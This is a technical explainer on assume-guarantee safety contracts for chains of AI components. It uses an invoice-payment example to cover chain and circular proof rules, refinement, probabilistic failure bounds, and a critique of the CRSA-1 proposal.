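# Assume-guarantee safety contracts for composed AI components

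## What is an assume-guarantee safety contract?

An assume-guarantee safety contract is a pair of conditions that an engineer attaches to one component of an AI system. A component here is a model, alone or with its wrapper code, that takes an input and passes an output on. The assumption states which inputs and setting the component is fit for, and the guarantee states what its output will be like as long as the assumption holds. Other people can then build a second component that relies on the guarantee, without looking inside the first. A component is upstream of any component that consumes its output. Software engineers have worked with such contracts since the 1980s, and several 2026 papers apply the idea to language models.

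Contracts address failures in which each component behaves as tested but the combined system produces the wrong result. For example, an accounts office might pay its suppliers using two components. An extractor reads an invoice and outputs the payee, an amount, and the place in the document where it found the amount. A payment component uses this output to draft the payment. The extractor's team tests it on a few thousand invoices and finds that it copies figures correctly. The payment team tests its component with made-up payees and amounts, and every draft matches the input. Then an invoice arrives with a subtotal of €4,180 and, after 20% tax, a total of €5,016. The extractor outputs 4,180, with the right page and line, and the payment component drafts a payment of €4,180 instead of the total. The extractor's team had meant "an amount printed on the invoice", but the payment team had understood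 "the sum we owe", and nobody had written down either meaning.

Engineers knew of this problem long before they used learned components. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reproduces 2008 market-research figures on embedded systems, in which 63% of integration, test and verification tasks ran late in the car industry, 56.5% in industrial automation and 66.7% in medical devices. It traces many failures between suppliers and buyers to incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use, which omit, for example, failure rates or interference through a shared resource.

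Schuler, in *Architecting Self-Adaptive Systems with Learned and Symbolic Components*, a doctoral plan at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, finds the same gap where a learned model passes a label or a score to rule-based code. Whoever wrote the downstream code has to guess how fresh and how well calibrated that output is, even if the model becomes more accurate. Fields (2026), in *CRSA-1 Compositional Runtime Safety Attestation Protocol for Multi-Principal AI Systems*, describes a search component with good results and a text generator that rarely invents facts, which together can turn a rare bad search result into a confident falsehood. Fields argues from plausibility and measures nothing, but the invoice case shows how easily such a failure can happen.

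### Assumption and guarantee

*Pacti* (2023), a paper on a software tool for contract-based design, gives the standard definition of a contract as a pair of properties (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component implements the contract if it satisfies G whenever its environment satisfies A. The environment is everything outside the component, including whoever supplies its inputs.

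In set notation, let M be the behaviours that the component can show, A the behaviours that the assumption allows and G those that the guarantee allows. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) has the classical test for satisfaction:

M ∩ A ⊆ G

A component satisfies an assume-guarantee safety contract if every behaviour it can have under the assumption lies within the guarantee. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) expresses the same condition in terms of individual states. A state satisfies the contract if it lies outside the assumption or the guarantee holds in it.

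A component satisfies its contract if its assumption A is false or its guarantee G holds. Suppose an invoice extractor assumes a legible scan of a single invoice. If someone gives it a photograph of a crumpled receipt and it outputs nonsense, it hasn't broken its contract. The payment component is unprotected, but the office knows that the mistake was made by whoever submitted the photograph. Benveniste and colleagues count this among the main benefits of contracts, which assign each responsibility to a definite party along a supply chain. However, a supplier can cheat by writing an assumption so narrow that hardly any real invoice meets it. Almost any extractor would satisfy that contract, so a buyer should read A at least as closely as G.

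For the invoice office, the extractor's guarantee has three parts:

- (a) the payee is in the office's register of suppliers;
- (b) the amount appears at the cited place in the document;
- (c) the amount is the total due.

A short program can check (a) with a lookup and (b) by reading the one line that the extractor cites. In the subtotal case above, (a) and (b) hold but (c) fails. To check whether 4,180 is the total due, a person or program has to find the total independently, which repeats the extractor's whole job. The office could have each invoice read a second time, but the second reader makes mistakes too. Schuler similarly distinguishes properties that a monitor can check directly, such as timestamps and explicit policy rules, from properties such as calibration, for which engineers need statistical tests or historical evidence. When the payment team relies on (c), it relies on how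 well the extractor did on earlier invoices.

Programs also differ in how firmly they hold a model to a condition. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of the places where ordinary programs call a language model, distinguishes three levels. A prompt-only constraint is one that developers state to the model but never verify. A code-checked constraint is one that the program tests, rejecting or repairing any value that breaks it. A capability-bound constraint is one that the model cannot break, for instance because it lacks the necessary tool. If the extractor's prompt says "report the total due" and nothing else enforces it, (c) is prompt-only. The register lookup makes (a) code-checked. If the payment component has no tool for releasing money, its restriction to drafting payments is capability-bound and holds whatever instructions an invoice contains. Determining the level requires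 reading the code, because the contract's wording doesn't show it.

Contracts are also limited because a proof relates a system to a model of the world, and the model may be wrong. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment record that stays within budget, which does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. Similarly, a forged invoice in the name of a registered supplier can satisfy (a), (b) and (c), because all three concern the register and the document. Somebody still has to determine whether the office owes the money by other means, such as checking a purchase order.

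Parts (a) to (c) are postconditions, which must hold when a single call ends. A precondition must hold when the call starts, and an invariant must hold at every step of a run. For example, "The day's drafts never add up to more than the approved limit" is an invariant, and it can break even if the extractor gets every invoice right.

This difference appears in language-model agents. *Soteria* (2026), a system that plans an agent's actions and enforces rules on them, gives each tool a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. It has separate specifications for the whole trace, which is the full sequence of tool calls. For example, the agent may cancel a reservation only if it looked up that same reservation earlier. Detecting a breach of this rule requires checking the earlier calls, not just the cancellation.

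*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) goes further and writes both the assumption and the guarantee as formulas about the order of events, which a supervisor evaluates while the agent works. For example, a refund request can create an obligation to respond at some later point. Until the response comes, the supervisor cannot report the guarantee as kept or broken, so it marks the contract as active. A contract on a single call, by contrast, can be judged when the call returns.

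### From Hoare logic to system design

The precondition and postcondition come from program verification. In 1969, Tony Hoare, building on work by Robert Floyd, proposed writing a claim about a program as a triple {P} C {Q}, which means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. In the mid-1980s, Bertrand Meyer turned this into a way of writing software, called it design by contract, and built it into his programming language Eiffel. The name comes from business contracts, since the caller of a routine must meet the precondition and in return can rely on the postcondition.

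As Benveniste and colleagues note, such pairs suit programs that carry out one instruction after another. When several programs run at the same time, one may change a variable while another is partway through a command, so a condition that held at the start no longer guarantees the result. Jayadev Misra and K. Mani Chandy's 1981 method covers processes that exchange messages. It requires a process to keep its guarantee for one message longer than its environment has kept the assumption. Without this extra step, two processes that rely on each other could both break their guarantees, and each failure would excuse the other. Cliff Jones's 1983 rely-guarantee method covers programs that share variables. A rely condition limits what the other programs may change at each step, and a guarantee condition limits what the program itself may change.

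Benveniste and colleagues derive Meyer's contracts from Floyd and Hoare, whereas *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) treats design by contract as one of several new names for the assume-guarantee idea. It also describes how the term "contract" then spread to the design of systems with both physical and computing parts, where it became an umbrella term, with extensions to timing and probability. By 2018 there were enough rival theories for Benveniste and colleagues to write a "meta-theory", a very abstract notion of contract from which they derive the properties that the particular theories share. Their worked examples are a parking garage and the scheduling of software in cars.

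### The contract in CRSA-1

CRSA-1 (Compositional Runtime Safety Attestation) applies this theory to chains of AI models. Ryan Fields self-published it in February 2026 as document 46 of his Auburn Governance Stack series. It depends on other documents in the series, especially MAI-1, which defines health measurements for a single model. Fields reports no implementation or experiments. No standards body has issued CRSA-1, but Fields hopes that a future European standard will refer to it or absorb it. The licence permits non-commercial sharing with attribution, while commercial use requires a separate licence. Fields also withholds the implementation specifications under patent claims. Changing the rules for combining contracts requires written consent, so an outside engineer who finds a mistake in the scheme is not free to publish a corrected version.

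Fields's proposal is interesting because it combines a contract with measurements taken during each inference (one run of a model on one input) and a cryptographic record. Schuler's plan has similar parts: a schema for the data that cross a boundary, a versioned set of rules, a runtime monitor and a decision trace. Neither Fields nor Schuler has evaluated the combination yet, so the case for it has to rest on what is known about the parts.

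Fields adds two numbers, δ and τ, to the classical pair of an assumption A and a guarantee G, so the contract is the tuple C = (A, G, δ, τ). The right-hand column shows an example contract for the extractor, with invented figures.

| Element | Meaning in CRSA-1 | Extractor |
|---|---|---|
| A, assumption | condition on the input distribution, the context and the infrastructure | legible scans of single invoices, in the mix of suppliers on which the team tested |
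| G, guarantee | condition on the output distribution, the internal state and the use of resources | (a), (b) and (c) |
| δ, violation probability | highest probability that G fails although A holds | 0.001 |
| τ, validity horizon | clock time for which the contract stands without a new attestation | 24 hours |

An attestation is signed evidence about what software or hardware produced a record. A component M satisfies the contract if and only if

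Pr[¬G(M(x)) | A(x)] ≤ δ for all t ∈ [t₀, t₀ + τ]

where x is the input, M(x) is the output together with the course of the component's internal state, and t₀ is the time of the last attestation. In words: among inputs that meet the assumption, the guarantee fails on a share of at most δ, and this stays true until the horizon runs out. If δ is zero, the formula comes down to the classical M ∩ A ⊆ G, give or take events of probability zero, for as long as the horizon lasts.

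The probability in Fields is taken over both the randomness inside the component and the distribution of its inputs, so δ is an average. Suppose the office handles 10,000 invoices a month, and eight of them come from a small supplier whose layout the extractor always misreads. If it misreads nothing else, its failure rate is 0.0008, which is below the limit of 0.001, so it still satisfies its contract.

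Fields lists three differences from classical contracts and describes them as specific to AI systems. One is that outputs are random. Models sample their outputs, and floating-point arithmetic does not always give the same result, so the extractor can read the same invoice twice and output two different amounts. A guarantee without exceptions would be false, which is why the contract includes δ. Contract theorists had already extended the textbook pair (A, G) to cover systems with random behaviour. The 2017 paper on stochastic contracts does this, and the 2015 paper mentions probabilistic specifications as an existing extension. The value of Fields's adaptation to chains of AI models therefore has to come from the details, such as how the δs of several components add up.

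The next departure is assumptions about distributions, where the definition is loose. Fields's contracts mostly concern a model's statistical health. In one, the assumption is that the inputs lie within the domain on which the operator calibrated the model and that the sampling temperature (which sets how random the model's choices are) stays within a range. The guarantee is that the entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, stays above a floor over a sliding window. Fields gives 10⁻⁴ as a typical δ for this contract, without supporting data.

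An entropy floor is a property of a run of inputs, so Fields insists that A is a condition on distributions, not on individual inputs. Yet the formula conditions on A(x), where x is one input. If A applies to the whole stream and the stream meets it, the condition adds nothing for any particular x. If the stream fails it, the contract gives no assurance about any x. Fields doesn't choose between the whole-stream and single-input readings. For the invoice office, it helps to split the assumption in two. The office can check whether a scan is legible from that invoice alone, but it needs something like a month's post to check whether the suppliers are in the usual mix.

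Finally, unlike classical contracts, these contracts expire. Fields argues that a model's inputs drift, its hardware degrades and its stored context goes stale, so a contract needs a new attestation after the time τ. That seems right for invoices, where suppliers change their layouts and the register itself changes from week to week. But the definition requires the failure rate to stay below δ for the whole period after t₀, and evidence gathered by t₀ covers only the past. A supplier can redesign its invoices an hour after the attestation. The horizon τ is therefore a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how well someone knows the rate of change. To set it, Fields refers to the drift of each measured quantity and to the freshness rules in a companion test suite.

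For example, an invoice from a registered printing firm reaches the extractor six hours after the last attestation, under the contract in the table. The extractor emits the firm's name, €5,016, and page 2, line 31. Its wrapper code takes the measurements, confirming that the name is in the register and that line 31 reads 5,016. Fields's list of measurements doesn't cover payees or amounts, so the office had to add these two lookups. The wrapper then computes the per-inference commitment, a hash of the invoice, the output, the measurements and the previous record, so that a later change to any of them would no longer match. The acceptance check happens at the boundary between the two components. The contract is in date and both lookups succeeded, so the output goes through; if the firm had been missing from the register, the payment component would never have received it. The payment component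 drafts a payment of €5,016, and for (c), that this is the total due, it relies on the extractor's past error rate.

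## When does one component's guarantee justify the next one's reliance?

The payment component can rely on the extractor's output if the extractor's guarantee implies everything the payment component assumes. Setting error rates aside, if the extractor keeps its guarantee on every invoice that meets its assumption, then its output for those invoices meets the payment component's assumptions.

Let M₁ be the upstream component, with contract (A₁, G₁), and M₂ the downstream component, with contract (A₂, G₂). The chain rule is that if M₁ satisfies (A₁, G₁), M₂ satisfies (A₂, G₂) and G₁ implies A₂, then the chain delivers G₂ whenever A₁ holds. The proof is short:

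- Suppose A₁ holds. M₁ satisfies its contract, so G₁ holds.
- G₁ implies A₂, so A₂ holds.
- M₂ satisfies its contract, so G₂ holds.

A longer chain repeats the last two steps at every boundary. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010), in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, compare such a rule to Hoare's rule for running one command after another, with the components as a pipeline. They explain that the rule is useful because, once someone has written down the intermediate condition, a program can check each component separately without examining their combined states. Two components with a thousand states each can have a million combined states, and checking some systems as a whole is infeasible.

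In the invoice office, suppose the payment component assumes that the payee is in the register and that the amount is the total due. It guarantees that the draft pays the supplier the total due on the invoice. Part (a) of the extractor's guarantee, G₁, covers the payee and part (c) covers the amount, so G₁ implies the payment component's assumption, A₂. The office therefore gets a correct draft for every invoice that meets the extractor's assumption.

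Now suppose the bank accepts only euros, and the payment team adds "the amount is in euros" to A₂. The extractor's guarantee doesn't cover currency. A Swiss firm in the register sends an invoice for 5,016 francs, and the extractor outputs the right payee, the right number and the right line. G₁ holds, but A₂ fails, and the payment component drafts €5,016. Both components have satisfied their contracts. This invoice refutes the claim that G₁ implies A₂, however many euro invoices were paid correctly.

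The extractor's team could repair the chain by rejecting any invoice that isn't in euros and adding this to G₁. Or the office could remove those invoices beforehand and add "in euros" to A₁. In that case G₁ alone still doesn't imply A₂, but the proof is still valid because it only requires A₁ and G₁ together to imply A₂.

### Replacing and combining contracts

The office can keep the old proof when it buys a new extractor if the new contract refines the old one. This means that the new assumption is at least as weak and the new guarantee at least as strong. An extractor that also accepts photographs and reports the currency would qualify.

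Comparing two guarantees directly can give the wrong answer, because a guarantee only matters where its assumption holds. Suppose two teams both assume a legible scan. One guarantees "the amount is the total due", and the other guarantees "if the scan is legible, the amount is the total due". Exactly the same extractors satisfy both contracts, yet the guarantees differ as sets of behaviours. Saturation removes this difference by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all behaviours outside the assumption. Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, note that every contract is equivalent to its saturated form. A saturated contract (A′, G′) refines a saturated contract (A, G) if

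A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

A component with behaviours M satisfies a saturated contract exactly when M ⊆ G. If the new extractor satisfies the new contract, then M ⊆ G′ ⊆ G, so it satisfies the old one too.

Composition turns the contracts of two connected components into one contract for the pair. For saturated contracts, the composed guarantee G and assumption A are:

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

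The guarantee is simply that both components keep theirs. The assumption is harder to read. If the people who send invoices had to ensure both A₁ and A₂, they would have to ensure that the extractor's output is correct, which is the extractor's job. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) relieves them of this. It adds the behaviours in which some component breaks its guarantee, and these never occur if both components satisfy their contracts. A condition E on the incoming invoices is therefore sufficient if

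E ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂ ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂

If E is "a legible scan of a single invoice", this test fails because the Swiss invoice meets E and both saturated guarantees but not A₂. Adding "in euros" to E makes the test succeed. The office can thus use composition to work out what it must ask of its suppliers.

The composed formula still mentions the extractor's output, which a supplier never sees. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) developed procedures for eliminating such internal variables from contracts about events over time, and added these procedures to the Pacti tool. The exact result may not fit their contract format, so to stay safe, the procedures may return a stronger assumption than necessary or a weaker guarantee than possible.

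One example is an emergency-braking system with three components. A supervisor reads the distance to an obstacle and commands the vehicle to move, slow down or stop. A vehicle component turns the commands into a speed, and a third component predicts the remaining clearance one second ahead. The vehicle component assumes that commands to move keep recurring. The supervisor guarantees this only if the road keeps becoming clear again, so by the chain rule, the vehicle component can rely on its assumption only under the same condition.

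Refinement and composition together let a company divide a project between itself and a supplier. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) describes a company that has a contract C for a whole system and finds two contracts whose composition C₁ ‖ C₂ refines C. The company can then build one component and order the other. If it already owns the component with contract C₂, it can calculate what to order. Narter and colleagues define the quotient C/C₂ as the least demanding contract for the missing component, so a supplier's contract X completes the system exactly when X refines C/C₂.

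### What remains when an assumption fails

An extractor that misreads a crumpled receipt doesn't breach its contract, because the receipt violates the contract's assumption A. The saturated guarantee G ∪ ¬A makes this exemption explicit by including every behaviour outside A. Without the exemption, the extractor's team would have to guarantee correct totals for all inputs, including blank pages.

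Loss of assurance can spread along a chain of components. Once the extractor's guarantee lapses, its output may fail A₂, and then the payment component's guarantee lapses too. A draft for €4 million would then breach neither contract, and nobody would be warned unless a program or person had checked one of the assumptions.

Engineers can limit the damage with a second contract that has a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee. *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts* (Graydon and Bate, 2014) gives examples from the software behind a lorry's fuel gauge. One contract assumes nothing and guarantees that a component writes only to the part of the memory stack that its interface allows. Another contains a formula that keeps the fuel level between 0 and 100%, whatever value the sensor sends. Similarly, the payment team could guarantee that no draft exceeds €50,000, whatever the input. This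 would cap the office's loss from a crumpled receipt, although the office still couldn't rely on the amount.

### Components that rely on each other

The chain rule works because reliance runs in one direction. If two components each rely on the other, the proof has no obvious place to start. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, state a Composition Principle that covers this case. A system guarantees M under an assumption E about its environment if three conditions hold:

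- the system guarantees M whenever each component i keeps its own guarantee Mᵢ;
- each component's assumption Eᵢ holds whenever the environment satisfies E and every component j keeps Mⱼ;
- each component i guarantees Mᵢ under the assumption Eᵢ.

Abadi and Lamport point out that assume-guarantee reasoning is circular, since it uses the guarantees to prove the assumptions and the assumptions to prove the guarantees. This is dangerous because "if P then Q" and "if Q then P" are both true when P and Q are both false, so two components can satisfy their contracts while neither does what its designers wanted.

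Kanno and colleagues study this problem in networks of controllers. They draw an arrow from one controller to another if the first can violate what the second assumes about it. For their contracts, they prove that the local contracts together ensure the global one if and only if every guarantee lies within what the neighbours assume and the arrows form no cycle. If there is a cycle, an engineer can group the controllers in it and give the group a single contract. The resulting component is larger, so a program needs more computation to find suitable control inputs for it.

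This theorem treats each behaviour as a whole, from the first step to the last. If the contracts also say when each guarantee must hold, some loops are harmless. Consider safety properties, which are properties that can only fail at some definite step, such as "no draft exceeds the limit". McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, uses the condition that if Q has held up to step t − 1, then P holds up to step t. Suppose one component meets this condition and the other meets its mirror image, with P and Q swapped. Then both properties always hold:

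- At step 0 there are no earlier steps, so both components must keep their guarantees unconditionally.
- Suppose P or Q fails at some later step, and let t be the first such step. Both held up to t − 1, so both must hold at t, which is a contradiction.

Each component thus relies only on what the other has already done. Misra and Chandy's rule for message-passing processes uses the same idea. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) uses PVS, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to verify that McMillan's rule is sound. However, the rule helps only if engineers can build components that meet the stricter condition. Kanno and colleagues know of no method that constructs such controllers for temporal specifications in general.

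The induction can fail for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. A liveness property never fails at a definite step, because the awaited event could always come later. Suppose two components each send a message once they have received one from the other. If each assumes that the other will eventually send, each can guarantee that it will eventually send too. But both may wait forever, and there is no first failure from which to derive a contradiction.

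McMillan showed that circular proofs can still work for some liveness properties if each obligation depends only on earlier ones. His example is a processor that runs instructions out of order, where each instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station until other instructions produce its inputs. *The circular compositional proof*, a page from a tutorial for the SMV verification tool, explains the argument. To prove that the inputs needed at time t eventually arrive, the engineer assumes that results eventually arrive for instructions present up to time t − 1. This is enough because the instruction that produces an input must have entered the processor before the instruction that uses it. The argument doesn't apply to the two waiting components because they have no such order.

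The same distinction matters for AI agents that revise each other's work. Suppose the invoice office has two language-model agents take turns editing its monthly payments report. Each agent's contract is that if every figure in the version it receives matches the ledger, so does every figure in the version it returns. If they start from a blank page, which contains no wrong figures, every later version matches the ledger by induction. If an accountant gives them a first draft that contains an error, neither contract gives any assurance about the later versions.

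The office also needs the report to be finished. Suppose each agent's contract requires it to eventually approve the report if the other agent eventually stops changing it. One agent changes "€5,016" to "EUR 5,016" and the other changes it back, over and over. Both agents satisfy their contracts because neither assumption is ever true. Every version matches the ledger, but the office never gets its finished report.

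To prove that the editing ends, the office needs a quantity that falls with every turn. For example, it could give the agents a fixed list of twelve comments and require each turn to resolve at least one without adding any. The editing would then end after at most twelve turns, as long as each turn finishes. A program that stops the agents after ten turns and passes the report to an accountant would also ensure that the editing ends, but not that the report is good.

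When components rely on each other's guarantees in a loop, failing to find a proof doesn't show that the loop is faulty, because the proof rule may be incomplete. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules are incomplete, meaning they cannot prove some true properties of a combined system, typically liveness properties. The paper also gives a circular rule that is both sound and complete, and an efficient way to convert its proofs into non-circular ones and back.

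### Finding the proofs automatically

The chain rule requires a proof that each component satisfies its contract. For a component that runs through many steps, engineers often look for an inductive invariant. This is a condition that holds at the start, survives every possible step and implies the property they want. Such conditions are hard to find for a large system, because they have to survive the steps of every part of it. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split the system up and search for a local invariant I for each component. It has to meet three conditions:

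Init ∧ A ⇒ I

I ∧ Next ∧ A ∧ A′ ⇒ I′

I ⇒ G

Init describes the component's starting states, Next describes its possible steps, and a prime marks a condition after a step. The search is easier because it involves only one component's steps and can use the assumption A before and after each step. Dardik and Kang prove that the local invariants together form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

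Dardik and Kang tested the method on two protocols for distributed databases. In two-phase commit, a coordinator asks several databases whether they are ready to commit a transaction, and no database may commit if another aborts. They divided the protocol into the databases, the network and the coordinator. An existing search tool, Endive, took 34.82 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol, compared with 15.44 seconds for the databases and 30.43 seconds for the network. The method therefore takes about 13% less time if the searches run in parallel, but more time if they run one after another.

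The other protocol is a version of Raft that runs at MongoDB and lets servers agree on a shared log of requests. Endive failed on the whole protocol. After Dardik and Kang divided it into three components, Endive succeeded on the smallest in 19.80 seconds but failed on the other two, so they wrote those invariants by hand. Dividing the protocol helped much more with proof length. Their machine-checked proof for the whole protocol has 1,686 steps, while the three local proofs have 61, 123 and 188, or 372 in total.

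Two protocols are weak evidence for a gain in speed, although the shorter proofs are easier to maintain. More importantly, the tool searched only for the local invariants. Dardik and Kang divided the systems by hand and wrote the conditions that one component guarantees and the next assumes. They describe automating that task as a significant research problem in its own right. In the invoice office, this step went wrong because the two teams never wrote down what "amount" meant. The method also needs an exact description of each component's possible steps, which nobody has for a language model, so proofs about neural networks require other techniques.

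### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The main practical objection to safety contracts is that no one can be certain their assumptions are complete. Suppose an existing supplier installs new invoicing software, which prints €5,016 in the continental style as "5.016". The scan is legible and the mix of suppliers hasn't changed, so the extractor's assumption holds as written. The extractor outputs 5.016, and the payment component drafts a payment of €5.02. The extractor had worked only because every earlier invoice used a comma for thousands, a condition its team hadn't thought to write down.

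Graydon and Bate argue that no procedure can rule out missing assumptions. Nobody can prove that a formal model doesn't oversimplify the world, and developers cannot reliably list everything their software depends on. They point to accidents with this cause and cite the inquiry into the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept a velocity value within range. On Ariane 5, the value overflowed. They call it "unsupportable" to reason about contracts as if their assumptions were complete. The problem is probably worse for a learned extractor, because its developers didn't write the rules it applies and cannot read them in its code.

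The chain rule is still logically valid despite the objection. If the extractor depends on an unwritten assumption, it doesn't satisfy (A₁, G₁), so one of the rule's premises is false. But this reply is of little use to the office, which can't tell that the premise is false. Computing the composition of the contracts can reveal that euros matter, because the payment team wrote that condition into A₂, but no calculation can reveal a condition that appears in neither contract.

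Graydon and Bate would keep contracts and add an examination of each new setting. When engineers put an existing component into a system, they should analyse that system's hazards, check the written assumptions, and search systematically for violations of unwritten ones. Evidence from earlier uses counts only if they find nothing in the new setting that undermines it. Graydon and Bate also propose adding two fields to each contract, one for how much confidence the evidence supports and one for whether the contract is confirmed or still a design target. They admit that no existing measure of confidence works well. Failure rates for highly reliable software, for example, usually rest on expert opinion, so an exact-looking number can mislead.

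These remedies are sensible, but they remove some of the benefit of using contracts. Graydon and Bate note that producing and checking safety evidence costs far more than writing the software, so reusing a component saves little if engineers must repeat much of that work. The payment team still doesn't need to look inside the extractor, but somebody has to study the invoices the office actually receives.

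The office can also check the extractor's output directly, which can expose a failure no matter which assumption caused it. But with the new invoicing software, the lookups for (a) and (b) would both succeed, because the payee is in the register and "5.016" appears on the cited line. Comparing the output with the purchase order would catch the mistake.

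## What happens when guarantees hold only with some probability?

The chain rule still works when guarantees sometimes fail, but the chain then delivers a correct result only with some probability. To bound the probability of failure, the invoice office needs the extractor's violation probability δ₁, the payment component's violation probability δ₂, and the compatibility gap ε, which is the highest probability that an output meeting G₁ still fails A₂.

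The payment draft is correct if the extractor keeps G₁, its output meets A₂ and the payment component keeps G₂. Writing Pr[X | Y] for the probability of X given Y, this means

Pr[G₂ | A₁] ≥ Pr[G₁ | A₁] · Pr[A₂ | A₁, G₁] · Pr[G₂ | A₁, G₁, A₂]

The factors on the right are at least 1 − δ₁, 1 − ε and 1 − δ₂, so the chain fails with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − ε)(1 − δ₂)

Suppose δ₁ is 0.01, ε is 0.02 and δ₂ is 0.03, and 10,000 invoices that meet A₁ arrive. The extractor fails on up to 100 of them. Of the other 9,900, up to 198 produce an output that fails A₂, for example because the amount is in francs. The payment component then gets up to 291 of the remaining 9,702 wrong. The total is up to 589 bad drafts, or a failure probability of at most 0.0589.

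Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so the office has to measure ε on outputs that met G₁, and δ₂ on the inputs that the extractor actually passes on. A δ₂ measured on other inputs may not be valid in the formula.

Fields uses a slightly looser formula for two stages, δ₁ + δ₂ + ε − δ₁(δ₂ + ε), which gives 0.0595. Adding the three numbers gives 0.06. For longer pipelines Fields switches to the product, so the total for a two-stage chain depends on which formula an engineer applies. When there are compatibility gaps, the total also depends on how engineers group the stages, although Fields describes the two-stage rule as associative. For three components with violation probabilities of 0.01 and gaps of 0.02, combining the first two first gives 0.0685, and combining the last two first gives 0.0691. The difference is too small to matter to the office, but an auditor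 who recomputes the total will find a mismatch unless the record shows the grouping.

The plain sum is useful when the office doesn't know the conditional probabilities. It may know only the marginals, which are the overall frequencies of events regardless of what else happened. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use a bound for this case that goes back to the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. If three events have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all of them happen together with a probability of at least

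p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

For guarantees that hold with probabilities 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the Fréchet bound is 0.94, so the chain may fail on up to 6% of invoices. It fails on the full 6% if no invoice has more than one of the three kinds of failure, in which case Fields's 0.0595 would be slightly too low. The bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, but all three probabilities must describe the same invoices.

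The existing contract theories for random systems differ in what they cover. *Probabilistic contracts* (Legay, Delahaye and Caillaud, 2011) covers systems that mix random behaviour with behaviour that can't be assigned a probability, and uses contracts to express a system's reliability and availability. Hampus and Nyberg name machine learning as one source of randomness, alongside hardware failures, communication delays and human behaviour. Any such theory has to specify which inputs are random and how they are distributed, which is difficult for chains of AI models.

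### Averages that don't survive composition

Suppose the office has 1,000 registered suppliers, and the payment team tests its component on all of them equally often. The component drafts correctly for 999 suppliers and always fails for the other one, whose account number has an unusual format. It fails on one test in 1,000, so δ₂ is 0.001. In the real office, however, that supplier is a wholesaler that sends 20% of the invoices. Even if the extractor reads every invoice correctly, 20% of the drafts are wrong.

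With δ₁ and ε both at zero, the formula for the chain gives a limit of 0.001, but the true failure rate is 200 times as high. Neither team has broken its contract, since the extractor made no mistakes and the payment component still fails on only 0.1% of the inputs in its team's test mix. The office made its mistake in the third factor of the product, where it used the 0.999 from the tests. The payment component succeeds with probability 0.8 on the inputs that the extractor passes on.

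An average also gives no protection against people who choose the inputs. A fraudster who discovers the supplier that the system handles badly can send only invoices in that supplier's name, and then every draft fails.

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, rule out this kind of composition, in which one component controls an input that the other treats as random. In the invoice office, the extractor controls everything that the payment component receives. Their contracts state which inputs are random and how they are distributed, so a buyer can tell a supplier what mix of inputs to expect and ask for a component that keeps its guarantee in 90% of runs. The other inputs are nondeterministic, and the component must cope with every possible value of them. If two components depend on separate, independent random inputs and keep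 their guarantees with probabilities β₁ and β₂, the pair keeps both with probability at least β₁β₂.

To get around this restriction, Delahaye and Caillaud insert a wrapper, a small component that passes on either a random value or the upstream component's actual output. The choice is unpredictable, so the downstream component has to keep its guarantee in both cases. The payment component would then have to handle any output the extractor can produce. The payment component always fails for the wholesaler, so the method would give no assurance about it unless its assumption excluded the wholesaler.

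The wrapper in effect requires a worst-case δ, a limit that applies to each permitted input separately. Such a limit still holds when the component is composed with any upstream component, because no mix of inputs can push the failure rate above it. But it takes a lot of work to establish. The payment team would need about 3,000 failure-free drafts for each supplier, or three million in all, to support a limit of 0.001 with 95% confidence by testing alone. Engineers can prove a worst-case property for some neural networks instead of testing for it, but only for narrow kinds of guarantee.

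Alternatively, the payment team can write the test mix into its assumption. If A₂ requires each supplier to appear equally often, the extractor's outputs violate it, and comparing the contracts shows that G₁ doesn't imply A₂. This fits Fields's description of assumptions as conditions on distributions. The real mix will never match the test mix exactly, so A₂ needs a tolerance. A convenient measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any set of inputs. If this distance is at most d, the failure rate is at most δ₂ + d. For the wholesaler, d is at least 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.199. If the other suppliers share the rest evenly, d equals 0.199 and the bound is 0.2, which is the true rate.

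The office can estimate its suppliers' shares from a few months of post. It can't do the same for every combination of invoice features that might matter, such as fonts, wording and layouts, because most combinations appear once or never. So the payment team has to decide which features to include in the assumption, and it may leave out the one that causes the failures.

Fields instead measures shifts in the mix by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and adds up the shifts at each stage to bound the shift over the whole pipeline. It justifies this by the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but KL divergence doesn't obey that rule. Suppose one type of input makes up 1% of the reference mix, 10% after the first stage and 50% after the second. The two shifts are 0.14 and 0.51, which add up to about 0.66, but the divergence between the final mix and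 the reference is 1.61. Total variation distance does obey the rule, so an engineer who wants to add shifts should use it.

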